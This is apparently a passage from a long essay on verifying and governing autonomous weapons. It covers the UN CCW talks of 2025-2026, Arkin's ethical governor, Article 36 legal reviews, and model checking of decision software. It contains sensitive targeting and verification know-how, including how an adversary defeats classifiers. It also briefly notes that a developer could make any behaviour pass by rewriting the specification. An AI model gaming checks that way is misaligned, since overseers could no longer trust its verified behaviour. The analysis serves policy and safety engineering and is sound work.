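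Attackers must also choose the less harmful of two attacks that offer a similar advantage. Researchers have begun to formalise such choices. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), describe a device that tests possible attacks for compliance with the law. A simple model for OBJECTIVE could list the available attacks, discard any with a doubtful target or excessive expected harm, and choose the least harmful of those with a similar advantage. For the radar beside the clinic, the list might be:

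| Attack | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Large missile now | 1 | 90% |
| Small missile now | 0.2 | 90% |
| Small missile in an hour, after the clinic closes | 0.01 | 60%, because the radar may leave |

The model can rule out the large missile without an exchange rate between harm and success, because the small one does the same job with less harm. It cannot choose between attacking now and waiting without one, because waiting lowers both the harm and the chance of success. It also cannot determine whether 0.2 expected deaths is excessive. A person has to decide both questions, in advance or at the time.

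### Arkin's ethical governor and its critics

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for building these rules into the weapon in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin's "ethical governor" is a component between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. It contains prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's directions on when and how to use force. By default it holds fire, and it permits an attack only if the attack is required by at least one obligation and violates no prohibition. It then searches for a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage acceptable, given the target's military importance. In a simulation, an aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because attacking that location was prohibited.

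Arkin argued that such a robot might obey the law more often than people do, at least in narrow situations, though he never expected it to be perfect. He reasoned that soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and that a robot has no such emotions and does not need to shoot first to protect itself.

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, objected that the law has no definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, because Protocol I defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that proportionality calls for human judgement case by case, and that nobody can program a robot in advance for every situation it may face. If they are right, more accurate sensors will not solve the problem, because the commander must weigh civilian harm against military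 advantage, and the two have no common measure. One delegation at the UN talks also argued, according to a UN transcript, that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a violation.

The cemetery demonstration supports Arkin only to the extent that it shows software can apply a prohibition once it has the correct facts. Someone must first mark the cemetery on a map or build a sensor that recognises one. Nobody has published the field error rates needed to tell whether robots would break the law less often than soldiers. Sharkey's objection is strongest for weapons that attack people, because "civilian" is much harder to define than "hostile mobile radar", although it is still hard to sense who owns a radar. The objection about proportionality also applies to weapons that attack equipment. The governor does not resolve it, because a person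 still has to decide how much damage is acceptable for each level of military importance.

### Leaving the judgement with the commander

Many governments and military lawyers take a third position, in which the commander makes the legal judgement before launch. The commander concludes that attacking anything of a certain description would be lawful throughout a certain area and period, and the machine only has to stay within those limits. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a consultation in which Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN group, asked states whether people can exercise judgement "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the system selects a target.

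This division of work suits machines' strengths, but the commander's judgement can go out of date. Suppose the commander has checked the surroundings of three likely radar sites, and each check has a 5 per cent chance per hour of going out of date, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, after two hours and about 7 per cent after half an hour. A mobile radar may also park somewhere nobody checked. Limits on time and area therefore help keep the legal judgement valid and make the system easier to verify.

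Rules of engagement can remove some judgements. If the commander forbids attacks within 500 m of any medical site, the aircraft never has to weigh harm to a clinic against the value of destroying a radar beside it. It must then leave the radar alone even if an attack would have been lawful. The rule also depends on a complete list of medical sites, and the list the aircraft carries may omit a clinic that opened in a tent last week. An attack that obeys the rule can still be unlawful for other reasons, so the designer should treat the rule only as an additional prohibition.

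### The UN group's draft text

The UN group built much of its text around limits of this kind. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. The December 2025 text was provisional. It asked states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures that include these:

| Measure in the December 2025 text | How OBJECTIVE compares |
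|---|---|
| Limit the types of targets | Hostile mobile radar vehicles only |
| Limit the duration | Two hours |
| Limit the geographical scope | 20 by 20 km |
| Limit the number of engagements | Two attacks |
| Prevent the system from significantly modifying mission parameters without human intervention | Missing from the order, so the software must ensure it |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Missing from the order, so it needs a recall signal or a timer |

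The measures call for limits but don't specify how tight they should be, so an area of 40,000 square kilometres would satisfy the wording as well as one of 400. A separate, more demanding provision prohibits using such a weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. To meet it for OBJECTIVE, a commander would need a boundary and also evidence about false alarms and the number of civilian vehicles in the area.

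The word "significantly" is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell from the text whether extending a search by five minutes is significant. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers objected to the word at a meeting in January. A designer can avoid the question by forbidding the aircraft to change any parameter, but that may not be enough if its software learns during the mission. The order could still read "hostile mobile radar" while the software came to accept vehicles it would have rejected at take-off. The designer should therefore freeze the classifier and its thresholds as well.

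By the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft included an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep this assurance. The July draft also added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but it dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC asked states to restore.

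The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that complying with the law requires human control and judgement in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on removing the references to design and development, ethical considerations, and all four of the July draft's technical qualities. Russia and the United States also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). For an engineer, the loss of "predictable" and "reliable" matters most, because those words would have tied the legal text to test evidence.

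That evening, the text still contained a paragraph on mission parameters. Türkiye stated for the record that it read this paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript of the same session, the chair explained how the group's definition treats orders like OBJECTIVE. Personnel who pick out a particular formation have determined the targets themselves. But if they name only a class, as OBJECTIVE does, and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the system falls within the definition.

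### The November 2026 Review Conference

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Jurist reported that they gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

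The United States favoured non-binding norms. Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law governs these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, it had also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

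Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. In October these seven had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). They and their supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward".

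The wording narrowed during the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text on screen at about 2:00 called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and describes the outcome as a defeat, but Jurist's account of the mandate agrees on the main facts. Designers will therefore have no internationally binding limits specific to autonomous weapons until 2028 at the earliest, unless states agree on them outside the CCW. They still have to design for IHL and their own country's rules.

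### Legal reviews before fielding

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends heavily on what it is ordered to do and where. OBJECTIVE might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a suburb with many broadcast vans. A useful review would therefore approve a weapon for stated kinds of target and surroundings, and those conditions would become limits on every later mission.

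The December 2025 text only recommended such reviews, and some observers told the chair that the reviews should be mandatory. By September the paragraph used "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to Protocol I, accepted this on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own existing obligations.

The United States has conducted legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this legal review, which assesses whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, from the senior-level review under Directive 3000.09, which assesses whether an autonomous weapon satisfies the department's policy. The policy review happens before development and again before fielding. Both the legal and policy reviews use test results about what the weapon can do.

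Machine learning makes this arrangement harder to sustain. Forces want to retrain a classifier on new data from the war they are fighting, and a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing may take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version. If a supplier retrains the radar classifier every month and a review takes three months, the newest approved version is about three versions behind the latest. A defect found at the end of a review may also affect every version built since the review began.

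The December text would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Someone would again have to decide what is significant. A designer could give the reviewers a measurable trigger, such as any rise in the false-alarm rate for broadcast vans or civilian radars.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them whenever they chose. Review would then run alongside development instead of beginning when the weapon is ready. An adviser could notice early, while changes are still cheap, that a design has no way to cancel an attack after launch. But a company may not ask about the features most likely to cause trouble. An adviser who helped shape a design may also be reluctant to find fault with it later, so a different lawyer should conduct the formal review.

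Others want to bring legal requirements into purchasing. At the March session of the UN talks, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented a report on how states could use faster procurement to implement their legal obligations, according to the session's page at UNODA, the UN disarmament office. A buyer can write into the contract the requirement to cancel an attack and the evidence the supplier must deliver. The UN's disarmament research institute has also prepared a field manual of realistic scenarios, each with legal questions, and delegates worked through them in September. Reviewers could adapt such scenarios to OBJECTIVE and ask whether the aircraft would spare the surrendering crew, the radar vehicle with stretchers inside and the clinic.

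## Why objectives are harder to verify than routes, and the objections

OBJECTIVE is hard to verify for several reasons, and some of them apply to ROUTE as well. The case for treating the two orders differently has five premises:

1. An engineer can judge ROUTE by the aircraft's own movement. To judge OBJECTIVE, the engineer must separately establish facts about other people's vehicles.
2. The engineer can put bounds on the situations that matter for ROUTE. The situations that matter for OBJECTIVE include an enemy who adapts.
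3. OBJECTIVE relies on a learned classifier, and nobody has a complete specification of what such a classifier should do.
4. Evidence about perception, decisions and actions comes in different terms, so the engineer can't simply add it up.
5. OBJECTIVE as written leaves out things that any competent person would take for granted.

If the premises are true, the kind of evidence that is enough to verify ROUTE is not enough to verify OBJECTIVE. It doesn't follow that verifying OBJECTIVE is impossible.

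The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group listed open research questions at its first meeting, at the US Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014. Redfield (2019), in *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, put the number at 26 and reported that researchers were adding new questions, on topics such as deep learning, faster than they solved the old ones. Leahy and colleagues trace most of the difficulty to uncertainty, especially about things the designer never thought of, and to context, meaning the legal, ethical and social circumstances in which a system makes a decision.

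### Premise 1: Facts that the tester has to establish

After a flight under OBJECTIVE, the tester has to find out what each attacked vehicle was, perhaps from the wreck, and search the 400 square kilometres by some other means to learn what the aircraft missed. Knowing that the order named a proper kind of target doesn't show that each vehicle attacked was of that kind. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes this point about the legal duty to verify targets. Even if mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, the object a sensor has just detected may be a lorry.

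One objection is that an aircraft's position is also a fact about the world, and its estimate of that position can be wrong. According to War on the Rocks, Russian forces in Ukraine drastically reduced the effectiveness of Western precision munitions by jamming satellite navigation or feeding it false signals. If false signals shift the position estimate by 300 m, the aircraft's log may show that it passed 40 m from a point when it actually passed 340 m away. ROUTE therefore also has a gap between WANTED and CHECKED.

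The tester can close that gap with a ground radar, because position is a physical property. Whether a truck carries an antenna is also a physical property, and for such facts the two orders differ in degree. They differ in kind for status properties, such as who owns the truck, because no instrument can determine those.

Another objection is that results can be easier to judge than methods. A commander who wants radars destroyed can count the wrecks without knowing anything about the software. The 2014 group's working definition of autonomy counted a system as having worked if it completed the mission. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026), which concerns drones that must fly without satellite navigation, recommends checking both that a system meets its specifications and that it can accomplish its mission.

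That is good advice for validation, but a single good result is weak evidence. Even with the earlier classifier, most of whose reports were wrong, an occasional flight would hit only hostile radars and leave the same wrecks as a perfect aircraft. Results are also weak evidence that the aircraft obeyed its prohibitions, because one that fired at a bus and missed would leave no wreck. And the commander needs to know before launch how the aircraft will behave.

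### Premise 2: An enemy who adapts

Suppose ROUTE is 240 km long and the aircraft flies at 200 km/h. Without wind, the flight takes 72 minutes. A 40 km/h headwind along the whole route would slow the aircraft to 160 km/h, and the flight would take 90 minutes. No wind of up to 40 km/h could slow it more, so this one calculation covers all of them.

OBJECTIVE has no such worst case. Nobody can name a truck so hard to classify that an aircraft that classifies it correctly will also classify every other truck correctly. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model features of the environment they don't know about, so they have to rely on their expectations. The system can also change its own environment. After the aircraft destroys one radar, the other crews may switch theirs off or park beside a clinic, so the second attack takes place under different conditions. Engineers usually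 give special attention to "corner cases", in which several conditions are extreme at once. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group concluded that this approach doesn't work for an autonomous system, because "the entire system is effectively one massive corner case".

An enemy also makes measured failure rates less informative. Suppose one camouflage pattern in 1,000 defeats the classifier. The classifier will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time in tests with randomly chosen patterns, but an enemy who discovers that pattern will paint it on every radar. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists three factors that set military robotics apart from civilian robotics: a thinking adversary, the intent to harm, and the pressure to decide faster than the opponent.

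The enemy can interfere with ROUTE too. If the aircraft's backup navigation drifts by 1 km an hour, three minutes of jamming produces an error of 50 m, and nobody can then guarantee that the aircraft will pass close enough to each point. Other aircraft may also cross its path, and their pilots can steer as they like.

Physical limits still help the engineer here, who can calculate the three minutes in advance and warn the commander. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 2.5 km in ten seconds whatever its pilot does, so the engineer can work out the sensor range needed. There is no comparable limit on how an enemy can disguise a truck. The difference in premise 2 is therefore one of degree, though a large one, because an enemy can act against both orders but has many more ways to defeat OBJECTIVE.

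### Premise 3: No complete specification for a learned classifier

Part of the software for ROUTE calculates the distance between the aircraft and the next point. A formula gives the right answer for any two positions, so an engineer can check the program against it. No one can write a similar formula for deciding which images show a mobile radar, so engineers train a classifier on examples. If they use 50,000 labelled images, they have specified the right answer for those images but not for any others. Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where the requirements are implicit in the training data. Engineers normally divide a requirement into smaller ones for each component and then test each component against its own. They can't divide a classifier's requirement into requirements for the individual steps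 of its calculation.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers may be able to use a weapon responsibly without knowing why it does what it does, if they can reliably predict when it will and won't work. Wood makes this argument about simple autonomous weapons, most of which follow clear targeting rules and use no AI. The argument is persuasive for these weapons because users can learn the rules. A learned classifier has no written rules to learn, so users have to predict its behavior from its performance on samples, and the enemy may present it with something the samples did not include.

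Checking software against a written rule is fundamentally different from checking it against examples. However, which kind of check is needed depends on the technology that carries out the order, not the order itself. A designer could use a learned controller to fly ROUTE, and some older weapons search for radars without any learning.

### Weapons that already seek a class of target

The Israeli Harpy is the closest existing match for OBJECTIVE. According to its manufacturer's description, cited by Sari, it flies to an area set before launch, circles there, and compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives onto the transmitter, but it calls off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

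Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, sees such weapons as a reason for calm. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Schneider, he said that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He considers a new system ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. Commanders have good reason to insist on this, because their lives depend on weapons that work. If armed forces could accept the Harpy without resolving the five premises, it may seem unfair to hold newer weapons to a stricter standard.

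Part of the answer is that the Harpy has something close to a specification for its target recognition. An engineer can read every entry in the signal library and test the weapon against each one. Deterministic behaviour is not always predictable, although CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* equates the two when it calls the behaviour of traditional homing munitions deterministic or, "in simpler terms, predictable". A trained classifier that nobody alters after testing can also be deterministic, in that it always gives the same answer for the same image. The important difference is that nobody can predict from a written rule what it will answer for a new image.

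Sari compares the Harpy, which identifies a target by the signal that defines its category, with another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, which learns the features of a type of target from examples. These learned features stand in for the legally relevant ones, so the SPICE-250's reliability depends on how well the two correspond. Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, treat weapons that use AI for targeting as a separate group for similar reasons, and list poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of these weapons.

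But premise 1 also applies to the older weapons. Horowitz says of a missile that homes in on radar, "maybe that radar is on top of a school", and adds that nobody controls the missile after launch. A signal library also can't show who is using a captured radar. Armed forces have accepted this risk, partly because they have mostly used automated weapons against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, as Sari notes. Their acceptance doesn't show that anyone had verified the weapons for a district full of other trucks.

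Horowitz's standard is still sensible for deciding whether to field a weapon, because the existing alternatives are imperfect too. To apply it, a force would have to measure the old and new weapons under the same conditions, including how often each attacks the wrong object. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) is more pessimistic, expecting AI weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, but it reaches a similar practical conclusion. It recommends rigorous governance and testing instead of outright bans.

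### Premise 4: Evidence that does not add up

In ROUTE, the engineer can add up the evidence because each piece of it is a distance. Suppose the position estimate can be wrong by 10 m, the planned path may pass 15 m from a point, and the aircraft may stray 20 m from that path. In the worst case, the aircraft passes 45 m from the point, which is within the 50 m limit.

Leahy and colleagues illustrate the harder case with a rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. An engineer has to reason about how the vehicle perceives the pedestrian from sensor signals, what it then decides, and how it carries out the decision. Each level is described in different terms. Verification may be feasible at any one level, but a claim about the whole vehicle has to connect all three.

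For OBJECTIVE, the engineer might have a test in which the classifier labelled 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, a proof that the software never releases a weapon without a positive classification, and firing trials in which 99 per cent of missiles hit their aim point. It is tempting to multiply:

0.99 × 1 × 0.99 ≈ 98 per cent.

But in the earlier example, with 4 hostile radars among 2,000 vehicles, only about 16 per cent of attacks would hit a hostile radar, because most of the classifier's reports would be false.

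A critic could reply that this is just bad arithmetic. An engineer who used the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate would get the right answer, and engineers routinely derive a whole system's reliability from that of its parts. The critic is right, so premise 4 describes only a difference of degree. But the correct calculation needs another kind of evidence, an intelligence estimate of how many radars are in the area, which the engineer cannot test. If analysts expect four radars and there is only one, the share of correct reports falls from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent, although the aircraft has not changed.

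There is also no agreed way to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other. A proof about a model, a set of simulations and a few test flights might all suggest that the aircraft stops after two attacks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) raises the open question of whether results from different techniques give different levels of confidence.

The engineer could avoid combining evidence by measuring only how the complete aircraft performs. Leahy and colleagues consider this for a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Collecting enough real-world data would mean using unverified cars for a long time, and for OBJECTIVE it would mean carrying out attacks with an unverified weapon.

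Even complete evidence about each aircraft may not be enough to verify a team. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), a paper on surveillance drones, points out that a team can break a rule for the whole mission while each vehicle follows its own rules. For example, four aircraft that each obey the limit of two attacks could together make eight.

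### Premise 5: What the order leaves out

The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group discussed a robot that goes to the shop for a gallon of milk. Its explicit task is to get the milk. Its implicit tasks are crossing the street, if the shop is on the other side, and never running people over. The group noticed that people explain their explicit goals well but assume that others understand the implicit ones, such as that collected data only counts if it makes it back.

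A human pilot would hesitate to attack a radar vehicle parked on a bridge that friendly troops need the next morning, but OBJECTIVE permits the attack. Redfield separates three questions a tester can ask about a robot and a cup: whether the robot can pick up a cup, which cup it picks up, and whether it should pick up a cup at all. The aircraft at the bridge does well on the first two, since it can destroy a vehicle and has found the right one, but it should not attack there.

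ROUTE also omits rules, such as avoiding airliners or keeping away from villages if the aircraft's engine fails. But most of these omissions are the same on every flight, so engineers can write the missing rules once for each type of aircraft. What OBJECTIVE omits depends more on the purpose of the mission, so someone has to think about it again for each new order.

Leahy and colleagues explain why legal and ethical requirements have become a problem for verification. Engineers used to deal with them during design, but whether an autonomous system meets them depends increasingly on decisions it makes in operation. People also expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, and "reasonable" is very difficult to write as a set of requirements.

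Some lawyers and engineers are more optimistic that the missing parts can be written down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan into formal legal instruments, which machines would execute after a legal officer has reviewed them. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. A reviewing officer would probably catch some omissions. But if nobody thinks of the bridge, the instrument will not mention it, and the aircraft will follow the incomplete instructions exactly. When a language model writes the mission, it can also introduce mistakes before anyone reviews the details. *AeroEval* (2026) therefore treats such a mission as an untrusted program that may be based on a misinterpretation of the task.

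Testing can uncover omissions too. An article in War on the Rocks about Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone argues that discovering new and dangerous behaviour is an important part of testing a weapon in development. One alarming simulation therefore does not prove that a weapon can never be safe. But a test reveals the problem with the bridge only if someone puts a bridge in the scenario and recognises the attack as a mistake. The engineer must then find the cause. The order may have lacked a rule about bridges, or it may have had one but the aircraft's map did not show this bridge. The 2014 group listed distinguishing a wrong specification from a wrong model of the environment as an open research problem.

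### Soldiers, pilots and licences

Armies have long given people orders like OBJECTIVE. Under mission command, which began in the Prussian army, commanders state the result they want and leave the method to their subordinates. Nobody proves beforehand what a lieutenant will do, so it is reasonable to ask why a machine should need such proof.

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines, and they reproduce an earlier assessment of how well machines can meet its principles. In that assessment, machines can meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance. They can only partly meet those of shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, and they cannot meet the principle of mutual trust. The limit on shared understanding matters most for verification, because shared understanding allows a commander to leave things unsaid.

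Armed forces check people differently from equipment. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* describes how the US Navy clears an aircraft through an engineering process that assumes a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer qualifies the pilot, based largely on trust in that person's judgement when something abnormal happens. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, who chaired an aviation committee on AI standards, suggested that regulators could certify AI with something like a pilot's check ride. Examiners already assess pilots without examining how their brains work. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) argues that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists.

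However, the 2014 group reported anecdotes of people who were wary of a robot but came to trust it far too much within minutes of seeing it work safely in a restricted setting. *A Driver Test for Self Driving Cars* (2016) also points out that American states require a minimum age as well as a driving test, so even a brilliant 12-year-old driver gets no licence. The examiner can test only a few manoeuvres because the applicant is supposed to be mature enough to handle the rest. Similarly, a pilot who recognises a radar truck in 20 photographs will almost certainly recognise it with mud on its sides, but a classifier with the same score might not.

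Machines are easier to license than people in one respect. Each pilot needs an individual exam, but evidence about one aircraft applies to every other aircraft with the same hardware and software under the same conditions. However, these aircraft also share the same faults, so an enemy who learns to deceive one can deceive the whole fleet.

Wood also compares autonomous weapons with animals in combat roles. Handlers can work with an animal without fully understanding its behaviour, as long as they can predict it and respond. This works best when the handler is nearby. An aircraft carrying out OBJECTIVE while the enemy jams its radio has no handler who can respond.

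The law does not require soldiers to be right every time. Sari recounts that the negotiators of Protocol I rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets were military objectives, because they considered it unrealistic, and required only what is feasible. Requiring proof that an aircraft will never violate WANTED would therefore set a stricter standard than the law sets for people, though a commander still has to ask how often the aircraft errs.

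In 2016, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, examined licensing for the Air Force. Its report, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, concluded that licensing could support confident use of autonomous systems, for which traditional testing would generally not be enough. But the scheme would need explicit requirements for safety and effectiveness, a model of the intended behaviour, monitoring in operation, and periodic recertification of systems that learn. Licensing therefore still requires a specification, because an examiner can't judge a system's performance without knowing what it should have done.

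## What formal proof and calculation can establish

An examiner who licenses a system sees only a sample of what it can do. Formal verification mathematically checks everything a model of the system can do, including sequences of events that no examiner would think to try. But a model of an aircraft with OBJECTIVE is useful only if it includes the mistakes the aircraft can make about other people's vehicles.

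### Model checking on a small example

Suppose the aircraft may make at most two attacks. Its software adds 1 to an attack counter when a missile lands, and permits a release whenever the classifier reports a target and the counter is below 2. An engineer can model this with three variables: whether the classifier is reporting a target, the value of the counter, and the number of missiles in the air. Each combination of values is one state.

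The model checker starts from the state at take-off, with no report, the counter at 0 and nothing in the air. It works out every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and tests the rule in each. After four steps it finds a violation:

1. The classifier reports a target.
2. The aircraft releases a missile, and the counter stays at 0.
3. The aircraft releases a second missile, and the counter still stays at 0.
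4. The aircraft releases a third missile before the first has landed.

A sequence like this is a counterexample, and this one shows how to fix the model. If the counter increases when a missile is released instead, missiles in the air no longer affect the rule, so the engineer can leave them out of the model. The repaired model has six states.

| Classifier's report | Counter | What can happen next |
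|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | A report appears |
| Target | 0 | The report disappears, or the aircraft releases a missile and the counter becomes 1 |
| None | 1 | A report appears |
| Target | 1 | The report disappears, or the aircraft releases a missile and the counter becomes 2 |
| None | 2 | A report appears |
| Target | 2 | The report disappears |

No event leads out of these six states, so a third release is impossible however long the flight lasts and however often reports come and go. Test flights could never cover every possible sequence of events. But the model represents only whether there is a report, not whether the report is true, so the proof would be the same if every report were false.

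Each fact that the engineer adds multiplies the number of states. To check the duty to search, the engineer could have the model record which of the 400 square kilometres the camera has covered. Each square is either covered or not, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10¹²⁰ and too many for any computer to go through. If the aircraft always covers the squares in the same sequence, the model only needs to record how many it has covered so far. That number has 401 possible values, so the model has 6 × 401 = 2,406 states. Adding a clock that counts the two hours in seconds raises the total to about 17 million, which a computer can search. Four such aircraft sharing one clock would have about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ states.

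The engineer therefore has to leave things out of the model and justify each omission. Leaving out the missiles in the air was safe only after the repair. Doing so earlier would have hidden a fault that was still in the aircraft.

### Checking decisions against beliefs

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) apply model checking to the part of an autonomous system that chooses what to do. Their group writes this part as a separate program, called an agent, which stores beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "an object is approaching", and it can be false. The model checker searches for any case in which the agent chooses an action that leads to a bad result according to the agent's beliefs.

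One of Fisher and colleagues' examples is a robot that looks for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The checker covers both the case where the sensors detect someone and the case where they don't. The robot can still leave behind a survivor buried under rubble, and Fisher and colleagues do not count that as a wrong decision. If they also assume that the sensors detect people accurately, they can prove the stronger result that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

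Attempts at such proofs have uncovered faults that are easy to miss in testing. The group wrote software to return a satellite to its path after a leaking fuel line pushes it away. If the satellite was asked to move somewhere else during the return, the software could try to steer it to two places at once. An aircraft with OBJECTIVE could have a similar fault if a recall arrived while it was preparing an attack.

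The group's work on unmanned aircraft comes closer to a military mission. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, checks decision software against three of Britain's Rules of the Air. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and never taxi without permission. They modelled the software together with a sensor unit, a navigation unit and an air traffic controller. A simple version satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds. A more complex version, an agent with 44 plans, also satisfied them, but each check took minutes or hours.

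They then planted a fault by removing the rule that avoiding a collision takes priority over following the course. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft would start turning right to avoid an approaching object and then turn left to navigate. The model checker found the fault.

In both versions, the simulated sensor unit sends alerts at arbitrary moments, and the checker explores every pattern of alerts. The proof therefore shows that the decisions follow the rules whatever the sensors report, but not that the reports are correct. Applied to OBJECTIVE, the method could prove CHECKED, the formula about the system's estimate, but not WANTED.

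Fisher and colleagues have good reason not to try to prove what every action will lead to, since nobody can model the real world exactly. They also point out that we judge people by whether they made competent use of the information they had. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, object that a robot's belief may not match what happens. If a model contains only the robot, a proof can show that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire, but not that the bomb hasn't exploded. The Liverpool proofs still hold, but they don't establish that the robot's beliefs are accurate. Fisher and colleagues treat that as a separate analysis, which they had not carried out.

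Another weakness appeared when Webster and colleagues changed their aircraft to turn left if the oncoming aircraft showed that it was about to turn left, as a sensible pilot would. This broke their original rule, so they rewrote the formula, and the checker confirmed the new version. The change was reasonable, but someone has to review changes to the specification as carefully as changes to the software, because a developer could otherwise make any behaviour pass by rewriting the specification.

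### GRAVITAS and the simulated survey

The Liverpool group checks the software before a mission. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2020) also uses a model checker during the mission to make the plan. The GRAVITAS team includes researchers from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and their example is an unmanned submarine that surveys areas of seabed.

The model represents the submarine's mission as a set of tasks, each with a condition for starting and an effect on the submarine's position, energy and progress. The model checker searches for a state in which the submarine has achieved its goals, and returns the sequence of tasks that leads there as the plan. If several sequences work, the checker selects the one with the highest score. Surveys and a safe return raise the score, and energy use lowers it.

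The same search can reveal that two goals conflict. In one case the submarine had to surface to report by satellite, but also had to avoid a hostile ship nearby. The checker found no sequence that did both. After the researchers added a task for moving away from the ship first, the checker found one. Such a check could also catch the conflict in OBJECTIVE between a complete search and second looks.

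Bride and colleagues proved that their planning model never produces a plan in which the submarine runs into an obstacle, runs out of battery during the mission, or surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. The proofs apply to the map and figures in the model, so they don't cover an obstacle that the sonar has missed. The basic movement task takes the submarine from one listed point to the next in a single step, so the obstacle check seems to cover the points but not the water between them.

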